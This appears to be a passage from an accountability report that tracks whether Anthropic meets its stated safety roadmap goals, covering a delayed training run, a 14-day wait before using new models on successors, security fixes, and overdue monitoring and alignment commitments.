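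Anthropic may handle the policy goals as it did the goal in July, when it declared that a document it had already published fulfilled it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei outlines legislation based on five principles, which include embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors, and a slower pace at the frontier. If Anthropic later cites this essay for these goals, the evaluator should accept it only for the topics it covers. Under the record's rules, an early document counts as much as a late one if its contents match the goal.

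The essay also announced that Anthropic intends to start the main training run for its next flagship model in January instead of November, a delay of six weeks or more, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that smaller research runs would continue. He also reported that the company had fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses and was training sensitive models on isolated computers. If outside evaluators confirm these security improvements, that would support both Anthropic's reason for the May deferral and the claim that the study of extreme security led to lasting controls.

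The new training date falls close to the deadline for the attack-investigation and monitoring goals. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security progress by January. The roadmap doesn't make the run depend on either goal, so starting it with both unfinished would not break a promise. But if Anthropic postpones the monitoring goal and starts the training anyway, the run will lack the records that were supposed to reveal sabotage or theft, and the launch criterion for a reasoned deferral will be hard to meet in a later verdict.

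The other new measure is a continuing commitment. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and the period could grow, as The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Measuring the wait requires a starting event, such as the end of training, and a definition of use that covers small trials by research staff. Assessors can first check compliance when Anthropic trains its next frontier model, by requesting the dates when training ended and when the first research team received access.

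Anthropic has not yet set a date for new alignment goals. In October it promised to publish more of its thinking, but on 11 November the newest post at the top of its alignment research page was from 9 October, before the promise. A reasonable time to check for a replacement is 19 April 2027, six months after Anthropic retired the goal. If there is none by then, "still reflecting" will be a weak explanation, and the record should show the goal as dropped.
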